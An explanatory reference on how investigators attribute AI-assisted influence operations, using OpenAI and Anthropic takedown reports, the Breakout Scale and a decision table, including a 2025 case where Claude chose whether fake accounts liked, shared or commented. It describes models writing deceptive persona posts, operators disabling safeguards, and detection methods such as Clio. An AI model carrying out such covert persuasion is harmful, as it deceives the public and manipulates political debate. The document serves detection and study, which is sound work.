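# Attributing AI-assisted influence operations to human operators or autonomous AI orchestration

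## Operator, decision and reach: the three things to establish

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape public opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political movements and commercial firms run such operations, often through fake social media accounts and websites that pose as independent. Since 2024, the companies that build language models (programs that write text in response to instructions, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude) have caught people using their products for this work. A takedown report is the account a company or agency publishes after finding and removing an operation.

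A reader of a takedown report needs to establish who ran the operation, who or what made the decisions, and whether anyone saw it. A phrase such as "an AI-run Iranian campaign" makes claims about the first two at once, but evidence that a campaign is Iranian has almost no bearing on whether AI ran it. Investigators identify the operator from traces that people leave, such as sign-up details, working language and uploaded documents. They determine who or what made the decisions from records of what people asked a model for and what software did with the answers. Reach depends on what happened later on other companies' platforms, where the model's developer sees little. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that its investigators' visibility ends once an operation is live.

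An investigator can therefore know a lot about one question and very little about another. Anthropic found an account that had Claude turn talking points about Kenyan politics into batches of exactly 50 tweets and make them look like spontaneous comment. Anthropic could tell from its records that the person behind the account had settled the political message before Claude wrote anything, and it judged that the tweets had reached no real audience, but it could not name the organisation responsible.

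### The terms

Definitions of an influence operation vary a little, but all focus more on deception about the source than on false content. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) defined influence operations as efforts to influence public debate and decision-making that rely at least partly on covert activity, and reserved "disinformation" for the deliberate spreading of false information. OpenAI's definition, used in 2024 and repeated in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), is based on deception about the identity or intentions of the people involved. Anthropic's definition is broader and treats concealment as typical but not required. Under any of these definitions, a hundred fake citizen accounts that post accurate electricity prices to help a minister are part of an influence operation.

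The operator is the person or organisation that runs the operation day to day, and the client is the party that commissions or pays for an operation run by someone else. OpenAI judged in its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) that the people behind one set of accounts were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company, working for provincial governments. On that judgment, the company is the operator and the governments are the clients.

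A persona is an invented identity, with a biography, views and a style of writing, that a fake account presents as real. A bot account is one that software controls for at least part of its activity. Bot accounts often use personas, but a person can also run a persona by hand.

A prompt is the text that someone gives a model to act on. People type prompts into a chat window or use a program to send them through an API (application programming interface), which lets software exchange text with the model without anyone at the keyboard. Heavy API use is evidence of automation, but it doesn't show that the model decided anything, since a short script can request a hundred comments an hour on a subject that a person chose.

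An agent is a language model connected to tools and memory so that it can take a series of actions without a new prompt for each. Orchestration means choosing and coordinating the actions of many accounts, as distinct from writing their text. Standing instructions are files or system prompts (text that software places ahead of each conversation) that set goals, personas and rules for reuse across many sessions. Anthropic reports that operators increasingly put their directions in such files rather than in individual prompts. This makes it harder to establish who decided on an action, because the human choice behind it may be in a file that somebody wrote weeks earlier.

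### Early practice: five operations in 2024

OpenAI published its first report on influence operations on 30 May 2024, as a summary (*Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*) and a longer study (*AI and Covert Influence Operations*). Over three months the company had banned accounts belonging to five operations: two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel.

One of the Russian operations, which OpenAI called Bad Grammar after its English, was new to investigators. Its operators asked the models to debug code that was apparently meant to automate posting on Telegram, a messaging service with public channels. They then had the models write short comments replying to particular Telegram posts, and appear to have published them from at least a dozen accounts. They asked for English comments in the voices of invented Americans from both sides of politics, and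 sometimes two of these personas took opposite positions under the same post.

The other Russian operation, Doppelganger, was already well known. OpenAI found four clusters of accounts with different habits, which suggested separate teams. One cluster produced comments in five languages for X and the meme site 9GAG. Two others translated or corrected articles for the operation's websites, and the fourth turned one site's articles into German Facebook posts.

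The Chinese network, Spamouflage, used the models as a general office assistant. Its operators used them to debug website code, summarize posts by critics of the Chinese government, and generate comments attacking the dissident Cai Xia and replies to those comments. Many of its accounts' posts still looked handwritten, in unidiomatic English, and these posts appeared both before and after the generated ones. The Iranian operation, the International Union of Virtual Media, requested long articles in English and French, usually a day before publishing them, and website tags just before publication.

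STOIC, a political campaign firm in Israel, ran the fifth operation. It used the models to write articles and comments and to invent personas of a specified age, gender and location. Its fake accounts then replied to one another. OpenAI identified the firm as the operator but did not name a client.

In all five cases the model was used for writing, translation or simple programming. People, or simple scripts they had set up, did the rest, sometimes badly. Bad Grammar published comments that still contained the model's refusal messages. The Iranian site once had a fragment of the model's reply among its tags. A Doppelganger account posted a generated comment about Ukraine with a video about Gaza. OpenAI described no case in which a model chose whom to approach or when.

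OpenAI found that the models let the operators produce more text with fewer mistakes, but it saw no sign that this increased authentic engagement, meaning views, replies or shares by real people outside the operation. Typical Doppelganger posts on 9GAG drew five to ten upvotes, mainly from the operation's own accounts, and between 15 and 200 downvotes. Its posts on X each had around 1,000 shares but no likes or replies, so OpenAI suspected the shares were fake. The Iranian group's accounts on three platforms had 10, 76 and 274 followers. The only visible views on some Spamouflage posts came from OpenAI's own investigators.

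These figures support a modest conclusion. They describe what was still visible in May 2024, after Meta and X had disabled many of STOIC's accounts, so the count for STOIC may be too low. OpenAI had also stopped STOIC's work on the Indian elections within a day of its start, so what that work would have achieved is unknown.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic both grade reach on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020 when he led investigations at the social media analytics firm Graphika. Nimmo later wrote OpenAI's 2024 study. The scale is based on how a message spreads, because outside researchers can track that but can rarely measure a change in opinion, and often do not know what change the operator wanted. It uses the insertion point, which is the community where the operator first plants the message, and breakout moments, when people outside the operation carry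 the message somewhere new.

| Category | Definition | An example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, with no spread beyond the community at the insertion point | A Polish Twitter campaign of 2017 produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and vanished within a couple of hours |
| Two | Either one platform with breakout, or several platforms without it | Spamouflage ran hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and only its own accounts reacted |
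| Three | Several platforms with several breakouts, but no mainstream media coverage | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the press reported it |
| Four | Breakout from social media into mainstream media | Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup from a fake Iranian-run website |
| Five | Amplification by a celebrity, politician or other prominent person | The musician Roger Waters repeated the false claim that Syria's White Helmets rescuers were "fake" |
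| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Emails that Russian hackers took from the US Democratic Party led to the resignation of its chair |

A category describes an operation at one moment. Nimmo placed the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll operation, low on the scale in 2014, at the top in late 2016 and low again by 2018. A category also describes only potential impact, because a politician may repeat a planted claim in a debate and everybody may reject it. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that the scale suits operations that seek wide exposure better than those that do not.

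In 2024 OpenAI put Bad Grammar in Category One and the other four operations in Category Two. It first reported a Category Five operation in October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The operation, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, originated in Russia and tried to damage Ukraine's image in Latin America. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, it ran a sham research institute that employed local people, and it probably prompted politicians in several countries to comment publicly.

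OpenAI did not identify who was ultimately behind Dark Clark, the operation it has rated highest for reach. It had the operators' internal reports, which they had produced with ChatGPT, but these are poor evidence of what the operation achieved. OpenAI could not corroborate everything in them, and the operators had asked the model to find incidents for which they could claim credit without having been involved. Even a firm Category Five rating would not establish whether the operation changed anyone's mind, and *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats the effect of AI-assisted campaigns on public opinion as unsettled.

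### The decision table

In 2024 investigators could mostly assume that people made the choices in an operation. That is no longer true in every case, and "autonomous" is too imprecise to describe the exceptions. The table below splits an operation into six kinds of decision so that investigators can identify whether a human, fixed code or the model made each one. Fixed code means software that follows rules a person wrote in advance, such as a timer. The table is this reference's own, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic uses it. The right-hand column applies it to Bad Grammar.

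| Row | What somebody or something has to decide | Bad Grammar, on the evidence from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the operation is for, and whom it should help or hurt | Human |
| Target | Which audiences, channels, people or posts to address | Probably human: the replies favoured three Telegram channels |
| Message | What each account says, and in whose voice | Human for theme and persona, model for the wording |
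| Engagement and timing | Whether to reply, like or share, and when | Human or fixed code; the evidence does not separate them |
| Publication | Which finished items go out, and from which account | Human or fixed code, perhaps the code that the model had helped to debug |
| Review | Whether the output is good enough, and what to change | Human at most, and careless: refusal messages went out |

The level of delegation is the number of rows in the table that the operator leaves to the model. Bad Grammar is at level one because the model chose only the words. Drafting counts as one row even if a person supplied the whole argument, since otherwise a campaign that used a model could get the same level as one that didn't. Fixed code does not raise the level. If a timer publishes posts at eight each morning, a person still chose that time, even though nobody acts at the moment of posting.

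At level three the model might also choose which posts to answer and when. At level five it would also publish the replies and judge the results, and the operator would set only the goal. At level six the model would set the political aim itself. None of the influence operations that OpenAI described in 2024 or Anthropic in 2026 reaches that level.

The number doesn't show which tasks the model handled. An operator could write every post by hand and let a model handle targets and timing, while another could have the model write and publish the text, and both operations would be at level two. Only the first operator has handed over orchestration, so the rows matter more than the total. Some rows will stay blank, and they should not be filled by guessing. Guessing that the model did a task makes an operation look more novel than anyone has shown, and guessing that a human did it makes the operation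 look more ordinary.

Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in the New York Times story *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that Iran, China and groups in Israel had released hundreds of agents that opened fake accounts and filled them with political posts "with minimal human interaction". Their unnamed sources were security researchers and US officials who were not authorised to speak publicly. If those sources are right, the model belongs in the table's message and publication rows, and probably in engagement and timing too, since the agents also coordinated the accounts' messaging. People still belong in the goal row, because they chose the cause and built the agents. In most of the campaigns, the people running the systems had also switched off the safeguards that would normally make a model refuse. "Autonomous" in the headline is therefore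 a claim only about the rows below the goal.

### Anthropic's range of autonomy

Anthropic has published its own range of AI involvement, but for cyber operations (break-ins and data theft) rather than influence operations. At one end, people used Claude in conversation as an engineering assistant to help write malware or phishing kits. Further along, Claude ran commands on victims' networks and copied out data, while a human made each targeting decision. At the far end, groups of agents searched for weaknesses, broke in and stole data from several victims at once, for hours or days, with minimal supervision.

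The middle of this range matches the decision table fairly well, because it differs from the far end largely in who chooses the targets. Elsewhere the fit is looser. An intruder needs no personas, so nothing in Anthropic's range corresponds to the message row. Software can also check whether an intrusion has worked, since a stolen password either opens the account or does not, so an agent can keep trying without supervision. It is much harder to check whether a reply has made a minister look more popular, so review is harder to hand over. Anthropic also counts jobs that ran on a preset schedule as autonomous, whereas the decision table treats a schedule as fixed code. Such a job can have "no human in the loop" even though the model has no choice about its timing.

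Anthropic attaches two caveats that also apply to influence operations. First, people kept the decisions that mattered most to them and were still heavily involved in choosing targets, making money from the results and reviewing what came back. Second, an operation's autonomy and its harm have to be judged separately. Autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, but in several of the most serious break-ins in the report, a human directed every step.

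The influence cases in the same report support the same conclusion. The widest authentic reach came where state media carried the material on radio and television, and in the Russian state-media cases, newsrooms that already had professional editors used Claude for sub-editing. A high level of delegation is therefore no reason to assume a large effect, since a level-one operation can reach a national audience while a level-five operation reaches nobody.

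### Deciding, intending and answering for it

A model can choose an action without having set the goal. Suppose an operator writes standing instructions to make a mining law look popular. An agent reads a hundred posts, picks a student's complaint and answers it at lunchtime in the voice of an invented engineer. The model chose the student, the hour and the tone, but the operator chose to run the campaign. The commercial bot network that Anthropic exposed in 2025 worked the same way, with Claude choosing when accounts should like, share or comment.

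Neither fact establishes who is morally or legally responsible. People can be responsible for things they set in motion even if they didn't choose the details. Others may choose the details in good faith. Dark Clark's local employees interviewed experts and wrote the reports that the sham institute published, but OpenAI, quoted by CNA, believes they had no idea they were working for a Russian operation. They made real decisions about content, yet few people would say they were behind the campaign. Assigning responsibility would require asking what the operator intended and could foresee, what the client paid for, what the model developer knew and when, and which country's law applies, none of which the decision table covers.

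## What developers, platforms and outsiders can each see

No single investigator holds all the records needed to fill in the decision table. The model developer has the conversations, the social platform has the accounts, outside researchers have whatever is public, and the police sometimes have the operator's own computers. The table below shows what each can usually contribute.

| Row | Model developer | Social platform | Outside researcher | Law enforcement |
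|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Yes, if the user states it or uploads a plan | Inference from posts | Inference from posts | Yes, from seized orders, contracts or witnesses |
| Target | Yes, if the user names targets or asks the model for them | Whom the accounts approached, but not who chose them | The same, for public posts only | Yes, from target lists or witnesses |
| Message | Yes: the request and the model's text side by side | The published text only | The published text only | Drafts and instructions on seized machines |
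| Engagement and timing | Only if the model, or code written with its help, made the choice | Exact times and signs of automation, but not what chose the time | Public times only | Scripts, schedules and agent logs, if they survive |
| Publication | Only if the model posted through a connected tool | Which account posted, and from which login | Which account posted | Passwords, account lists or witnesses |
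| Review | Yes, if the user returns drafts or uploads reports | No | No | Internal reports or witnesses |

### What each party holds

A developer keeps the prompts, the model's outputs, and the user's sign-up, connection and payment details. If the model worked as an agent, the developer also has its tool calls, which are requests for other software to take an action such as searching a website or publishing a post. The conversations are most useful for the message row, but users often reveal more than they need to. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes an operation named No Bell that produced pro-Russian articles about African politics. Its user sometimes pasted in Russian instructions from someone they called their manager, including edits and detailed feedback on drafts, so a human belongs in the review row. If the user had only copied finished articles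 out of the chat window, OpenAI would have had no evidence of any review.

A social platform records logins, the exact times of posts and replies, and connections between accounts, such as a shared administrator. It can often tell whether software sent a reply, but usually not whether a timer or a model's output triggered it, because both kinds of reply can arrive through the same automated connection. Some platform data is public. In an operation that OpenAI called Trolling Stone, six Facebook Pages posed as Argentinian news outlets and defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Facebook listed the administrators' locations for four of the Pages as Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. OpenAI judged that parts of the ChatGPT activity had very likely come from the same three countries.

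Outside researchers work from public posts, archives and registers, which can be enough to expose a fake persona. Many of the No Bell articles were credited to Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI's investigators found no trace of him in Norway's national research database or the university's library, and his photograph also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. Outsiders could have made the same checks, but they could not have learned from them who commissioned the articles or whether a model wrote them.

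Police and prosecutors can seize computers and question people, so they have the best chance of establishing what an operator intended. In 2023 the US Department of Justice accused Chinese police officers of using fake accounts to harass dissidents in the United States and elsewhere. By OpenAI's account, the allegations covered hacked livestreams and attempts to recruit sympathetic influencers. A court tests such claims only if the case goes to trial. Testimony is also better evidence of human decisions than of a model's, because a witness can remember choosing a target but may not know why an agent answered one post and ignored the next. To find that out, investigators would need the agent's logs, from a seized machine or the developer.

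### Matching text and passing on leads

A developer can most directly connect its records with a platform's by searching public posts for text that its model generated. OpenAI did this with a group of accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The group's main user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI then found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. A researcher who saw only the posts would not have known that one person had requested all six, and OpenAI would not have known from its ChatGPT records alone that anyone had published them.

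The match shows that the model wrote the text at one user's request, but not who published it. OpenAI could not confirm how the text reached the accounts, some of which also seem to have posted material that its models had not written. The match would look the same whether one person controlled all six accounts or the user supplied text to several other people. The publication row therefore stays blank, as does the row for engagement and timing.

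Because all the tweets came from one prompt, OpenAI could also compare their views. The most viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that an account's following probably mattered more than AI's use in writing the text. Six tweets are a small sample, and their wording varied, but the gap in views is very large.

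A match is more convincing if the text is long or unusual, and if the model generated it before it appeared in public. If the text was already public, the user may have pasted in an existing post for translation. OpenAI could establish this order for an article that attacked Rolling Stone's coverage of Rudnev. A Russian-speaking user edited it with ChatGPT on 26 October 2025, and it came out the next day under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist. Investigators also have to allow for small edits. A Ghanaian website published a No Bell article without the dashes in ChatGPT's version, which left the text garbled but still recognisable.

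Companies cannot search one another's records, so they share indicators, which are details such as a web domain, an account name or a server address that help another company find the same operation on its own service. Anthropic shares indicators with other companies and research partners. Companies also exchange tips, which can be less specific. OpenAI began investigating No Bell after a lead from Meta, and Anthropic found the Kenyan tweets after a tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service. The research group INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip about a Russian operation in the Central African Republic and also confirmed the identities of people involved.

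Because of this cooperation, agreement between reports is weaker evidence than it looks. If Meta tells OpenAI that an account looks Russian and OpenAI later says the same, the second report is independent confirmation only if each company has its own evidence. In No Bell there was evidence on both sides, since OpenAI had the manager's Russian instructions and Facebook's public data placed administrators of some Pages in Russia and Ukraine.

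### Searching millions of conversations

Without a tip, a developer has to find an operation among millions of ordinary conversations, far more than its staff could read. Anthropic has described two ways to narrow the search. One is Clio, which groups conversations by what people are using Claude for. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details, and software gathers similar descriptions into clusters. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information could leak from Clio, adds that it discards clusters with few conversations or users (fewer than 50 conversations, for example). A model then grades each cluster's summary from 1 to 5 for privacy.

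Clustering can expose a pattern that isn't visible in any one conversation. A request for a comment about electricity prices is unremarkable, but the same request from forty accounts is worth investigating. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports coordinated misuse of this kind, including automated spam spread over several accounts. The method is less suited to an operation that one person runs from one account, which could be excluded along with other small clusters if investigators applied Clio's minimum cluster size.

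The other method is hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. A reviewer can start with the overall pattern and look for detail where something seems wrong. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* how Anthropic applied this method to a feature launched in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a computer. They call the work early research with room to improve. Both methods produce leads, but an investigator still has to read the underlying conversations to establish who made a decision.

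### A refused request and the reports that followed

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help planning a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The user's plan had six themes: negative comments about her, her position on immigration, the cost of living, her supposed far-right sympathies, anger at US tariffs, and praise for conditions in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to help, and the user stopped for a while.

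At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign. The report covered five of the six themes, omitting Inner Mongolia, and claimed the operation had launched several hashtags. OpenAI searched for them and found one, a rare phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont", on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot. Many of the accounts using it dated from late October. Their posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, although one Pixiv user had labelled four out of five cartoons as AI-generated.

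So the operation had apparently gone ahead with other tools. The refusal kept ChatGPT out of the planning, but it also kept OpenAI from seeing the rest of it. OpenAI learned what happened next only because the user asked ChatGPT for help with the paperwork.

OpenAI's evidence supports the following entries in the decision table:

| Row | The campaign against Takaichi |
|---|---|
| Goal | Human: the user set out to discredit her |
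| Target | Human for the choice of Takaichi; unknown for the choice of particular audiences or posts |
| Message | Human for the themes; for the wording, at least some probably from a model that OpenAI did not run |
| Engagement and timing | Unknown |
| Publication | Unknown |
| Review | At least partly human: the user prepared status reports, with ChatGPT as editor |

The same user had ChatGPT edit regular reports on what the user called "cyber special operations", a much larger effort against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. One report claimed that 300 people in the user's province were working on it, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. Together, the reports referred to thousands of fake accounts, more than 300 foreign platforms and over 100 tactics. They also described using AI for monitoring, translation and writing, mainly with models that the teams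 ran on their own machines, including the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. If that is true, no outside company has a record of what the teams asked those models to do.

Like Dark Clark's internal reports, these are weak evidence on their own, so OpenAI looked for public traces of what they described. One prompt mentioned a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents, and gave the site's unusual Chinese name. The same name was the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage, the Chinese network from its first influence report, in 2024. Meta had attributed Spamouflage in 2023 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

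In another prompt, the user described how operators had spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was still alive. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported the same hoax in October 2023. OpenAI also found an X account calling itself Jie's funeral committee, which had posted an obituary that August. OpenAI said the post closely resembled what the user had described, but did not claim that this proved who ran the account. Somebody could have learned about the obituary from the news. The rare hashtag is better evidence, because the user reported it within days of its first appearance, when it had spread very little.

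OpenAI could not confirm much of the rest, including whether the teams had used the Chinese models. According to the user, operators had filed thousands of false complaints against a dissident called Hui Bo until X restricted his account. OpenAI could see that the account was restricted, but only X would know who had complained and whether the complaints had caused the restriction. Other claims concerned events offline. The user said that officers had posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident and that operators had forged documents from an American county court. OpenAI wrote that it could not "prove or disprove all the user's claims". It also did not publish the account records behind its description of the user as someone associated with Chinese law enforcement.

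The campaign seems to have failed. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had at most four views each, the most popular Pixiv image had 108, and most of the tweets had no engagement. But the user said platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, so OpenAI's count was probably incomplete. The user also reported little engagement for the wider effort. In one update, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms had received over 300 shares or comments.

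### What takedown reports leave out

Developers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that the operations in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it selected the most notable and novel ones. This is a sensible way to warn other companies about new methods, but the reports can't be used to estimate how common those methods are. If five of nine published influence cases involved an agent, it would not follow that more than half of all influence operations use one, because a developer that has already described ten simple content farms has little reason to describe another.

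Detection adds another bias before anyone chooses what to publish. Investigators can describe an operator's goals most fully when the operator has typed them into a chat window. Operators who ask only for neutral-sounding translations leave less evidence, and those who use no commercial model leave a developer none. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent operators who tell a model what they are doing. Many of the reported operations look bureaucratic, with managers, quotas and progress updates. Such operations may generally work this way, or people who write progress updates may be easier to catch.

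Outsiders also have to rely on the developer's description of its evidence. Takedown reports usually contain screenshots of posts, a few translated excerpts and summaries of what users asked for, but very few complete conversations. Developers have good reasons to withhold these, since they may contain personal information about the people targeted or help operators avoid detection. But summaries can omit details that matter for attribution. "The actor used AI to engage with critics" could mean that the user asked for replies to a particular post or that the user asked which post to answer, and these are different entries in the target row.

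A developer such as Anthropic may notice an operation while somebody is still building it, whereas a platform usually notices once posts are circulating. Early detection can prevent harm, but the developer may then be describing plans that were never carried out. OpenAI found a group, likely in China, drafting emails that offered paid consulting work to US state officials and policy analysts, but could not determine whether the group had sent any. Low reach is also hard to interpret when the developer has cut an operation short, as OpenAI did with STOIC's work on the Indian elections.

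A developer also has no logs of work done with other models. The No Bell user asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Gemini, Google's model, and later asked it to alter an image that seemed to have come from Gemini. OpenAI and Google would each have had part of that record. When an operator runs a model on a private machine, as in the Chinese case, the rest of the record may exist only on the operator's hard drive. A developer that finds no sign of an agent in its logs can therefore say that its own model did not act as one, but it can't rule out an agent elsewhere in the operation.

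### When the developer is also the target

In June 2026, OpenAI reported on two likely Chinese campaigns about American technology policy, a subject in which it had an unusually direct interest. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) names the campaigns "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs", and attributes the first to the private Chinese contractor described earlier. OpenAI needs data centres to run its models, and it concluded that the second campaign was connected to accounts spreading false claims about the company. Foreign influence was already a political issue. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), a story by the US broadcaster NPR, reports that wealthy investors and a member of President Trump's cabinet had been claiming that foreign money was behind local opposition to data centres. A week before OpenAI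 published, the chairman of a congressional committee had asked the government for a briefing on Chinese influence.

The evidence on Data Center Bandwagon came mainly from ChatGPT accounts. Their users wrote in Simplified Chinese, hid their location, and asked for comments that sounded like ordinary Americans. They had ChatGPT draw comic strips about rising prices in a power grid's capacity auction, in which generators are paid to be available when demand is high. Accounts that OpenAI thought were probably fake posted the strips on X with links to genuine news stories. The users also uploaded a report on how to build a lasting presence on Facebook and asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. That code could belong in the publication row as fixed code. OpenAI did not describe a model choosing whom to approach or when.

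OpenAI published screenshots of the posts and described the prompts and the uploaded reports, but it did not name the contractor or release the conversations. Readers can check that such posts existed and that their subject was a real local grievance, but they have to trust OpenAI about who the contractor was and which governments it worked for.

The evidence in Tech and Tariffs is thinner. Its users also wrote in Simplified Chinese, and had ChatGPT produce cartoons and comments criticising US tariffs. They told it to show President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. They used vocabulary typical of China's public security system, and one called their own accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for groups of paid or coordinated commenters. OpenAI thought the users were probably supporting the Chinese Communist Party's interests but could not identify the institution they belonged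 to.

From late 2025, a set of X accounts attacked OpenAI by claiming that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data, which OpenAI says was untrue. None of them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so text matching could not connect them with this campaign, and the link rests on how they behaved on X. They repeatedly interacted with and amplified the Tech and Tariffs accounts, in one case reposting a ChatGPT-generated claim that US intelligence agencies had hacked mobile networks. On another occasion, accounts from both groups quoted the same tweet by an unrelated user within a few hours, and every account that quoted it looked fake.

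This is reasonable evidence that the two groups were coordinated, and OpenAI's "likely" seems about right. It is weaker evidence that they had the same operator or client, because a commercial network can promote posts for several customers. X had independently suspended the accounts from the shared-tweet episode, which supports the view that they were fake but doesn't show who ran them. X's login records might settle the question. OpenAI was more cautious about another overlap, in which one account had posted images of the Philippine president that also appeared in an earlier Chinese operation. OpenAI said this was not enough to establish a connection.

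OpenAI's interests show more in how it presented these findings than in the findings themselves. It called data centres a foundation of US technological leadership and "the broader democratic AI ecosystem", and compared the attacks on it with earlier Chinese campaigns against Western mining companies. It also published a separate report on two campaigns that had almost no audience. But its main factual conclusions gave little support to blaming China for the opposition. It rated Tech and Tariffs as Category One, found that neither campaign had spread meaningfully, and said that public concern about energy prices already existed. Ben Nimmo, by then OpenAI's principal investigator on the subject, told reporters that the operation had tried to interfere in an existing debate and that there were no signs it had succeeded.

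Outsiders mostly accepted that the accounts existed but argued about their significance. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: ‘Likely’ Chinese influence operation tried to use ChatGPT to stir debate on data centers* said that OpenAI "is not a neutral party" and had not directly attributed the campaigns to the Chinese government. BGR's *Fake Chinese Accounts Are Reportedly Poisoning Americans' Stance On Data Centers* advised readers to weigh the findings against other research because OpenAI stands to gain so much from building more data centres. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* predicted that politicians who favour data centres would cite such reports as proof of foreign interference, whatever the reports concluded.

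Global Times' *OpenAI’s China-linked ChatGPT accounts claim lacks evidence* quoted experts who called the accusation baseless. One of them, the industry analyst Ma Jihua, cited OpenAI's own finding that the campaign had not spread. That finding does not make the accusation baseless, because a Chinese contractor can also run an unsuccessful campaign. Global Times belongs to the Chinese state, so it also had an interest in the answer.

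Darren Linvill, who co-directs a centre at Clemson University that tracks foreign influence campaigns, told NPR that "we haven't found much" evidence of a coordinated Chinese effort against data centres. His remark was about the wider theory and is compatible with OpenAI's report of a small campaign that few people saw. None of this coverage included an independent check of the ChatGPT records, which only OpenAI could have shared.

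## Finding who decided: the Claude bot network of 2025

On 23 April 2025, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* that a commercial service had used Claude to run more than a hundred fake accounts on X and Facebook. Many earlier operations had used a model to write posts. According to the report, this one also used Claude to decide whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore other users' posts. Anthropic called it the most novel misuse in the report.

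### What Anthropic found

The operator sold what Anthropic called "influence-as-a-service". It kept a separate set of political narratives for each of its clients, all of whom were outside the United States. The narratives looked like those of state-affiliated campaigns, but Anthropic had not confirmed that any government was involved. Anthropic banned the operator after investigating with Clio, hierarchical summarisation and classifiers that check requests and answers for signs of harm.

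Anthropic published a short summary and a longer report. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, took further details from Anthropic's researchers Ken Lebedev, Alex Moix and Jacob Klein. The accounts served at least four campaigns. Some promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. Others discussed energy security with Europeans or cultural identity with Iranians, supported Albanian political figures, or praised development projects and politicians in Kenya. The views were mostly moderate, and the operator wanted the accounts to last.

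These countries were not necessarily clients. Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Chatbot Used for Automated Political Messaging* described the narratives as favourable to the UAE, Iran, Kenya and several European nations, whereas The Hacker News wrote that they supported or undermined those countries' interests. A post about Iranian identity could serve Iran's government or its opponents, depending on its content.

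Claude helped create the personas and keep them consistent, and it wrote replies in each persona's voice and language. It also wrote prompts for two image generators and judged the resulting images. The operator stored the personas in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that software can read. According to The Hacker News, the system let the operator track and update each persona's attributes, engagement history and narrative themes across many accounts at once. A stored history makes an account less likely to contradict its earlier posts.

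### One decision from start to finish

Anthropic's summary doesn't reproduce any prompts, but the tasks it lists imply that the software gives Claude a persona, a client's objective and a post, and that Claude then returns an action. The record below is invented, including the town and the people in it.

| Part of the exchange | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Persona record | "Ilse", 44, runs a bakery in the port of Varn; practical, mildly pro-business; praised the new ferry last week |
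| Client objective | Make residents more favourable to a planned container terminal |
| Target post | A real fisherman writes that dredging for the terminal will ruin his season |
| Permitted actions | Like, share, comment or ignore |
| Claude's answer | Comment, sympathising with the fisherman and mentioning customers whose children left town to find work |

Software combines the first four items and sends them to Claude. Claude reads the post as a complaint, judges that a like would help the wrong side, and returns the word "comment" with a sentence or two for Ilse to post. The software then publishes the reply from Ilse's account and adds it to her history, so the next decision for her account starts from a slightly different record.

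Before Claude saw anything, someone chose the terminal as the cause, approved the persona Ilse and limited her to four actions. Claude then decided to answer the fisherman's complaint and chose what to say. It might have ignored him, and perhaps would have if the persona had a different history.

The example doesn't show whether code or Claude found the fisherman's post, and Anthropic's summary is consistent with either. If code collected every post that contained the word "terminal", Claude only chose among those posts. If Claude had a search tool and used it to look for unhappy residents, it also chose whom to approach.

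### Filling in the decision table

| Row | Who or what decided | Evidence and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Human | The operator promoted its clients' political narratives |
| Target | Probably human for countries and audiences; unknown for the supply of posts; Claude for turning some of them down | Claude could tell an account to ignore a post |
| Message | Human for the themes, Claude for the wording | Claude wrote replies in each persona's voice |
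| Engagement and timing | Claude for the action; unknown for the hour | Claude chose between liking, sharing, commenting and ignoring |
| Publication | Probably fixed code | Anthropic calls the accounts bots, but does not say whether a person approved what they did |
| Review | Claude for generated images; unknown for replies and results | Claude evaluated the output of the image generators |

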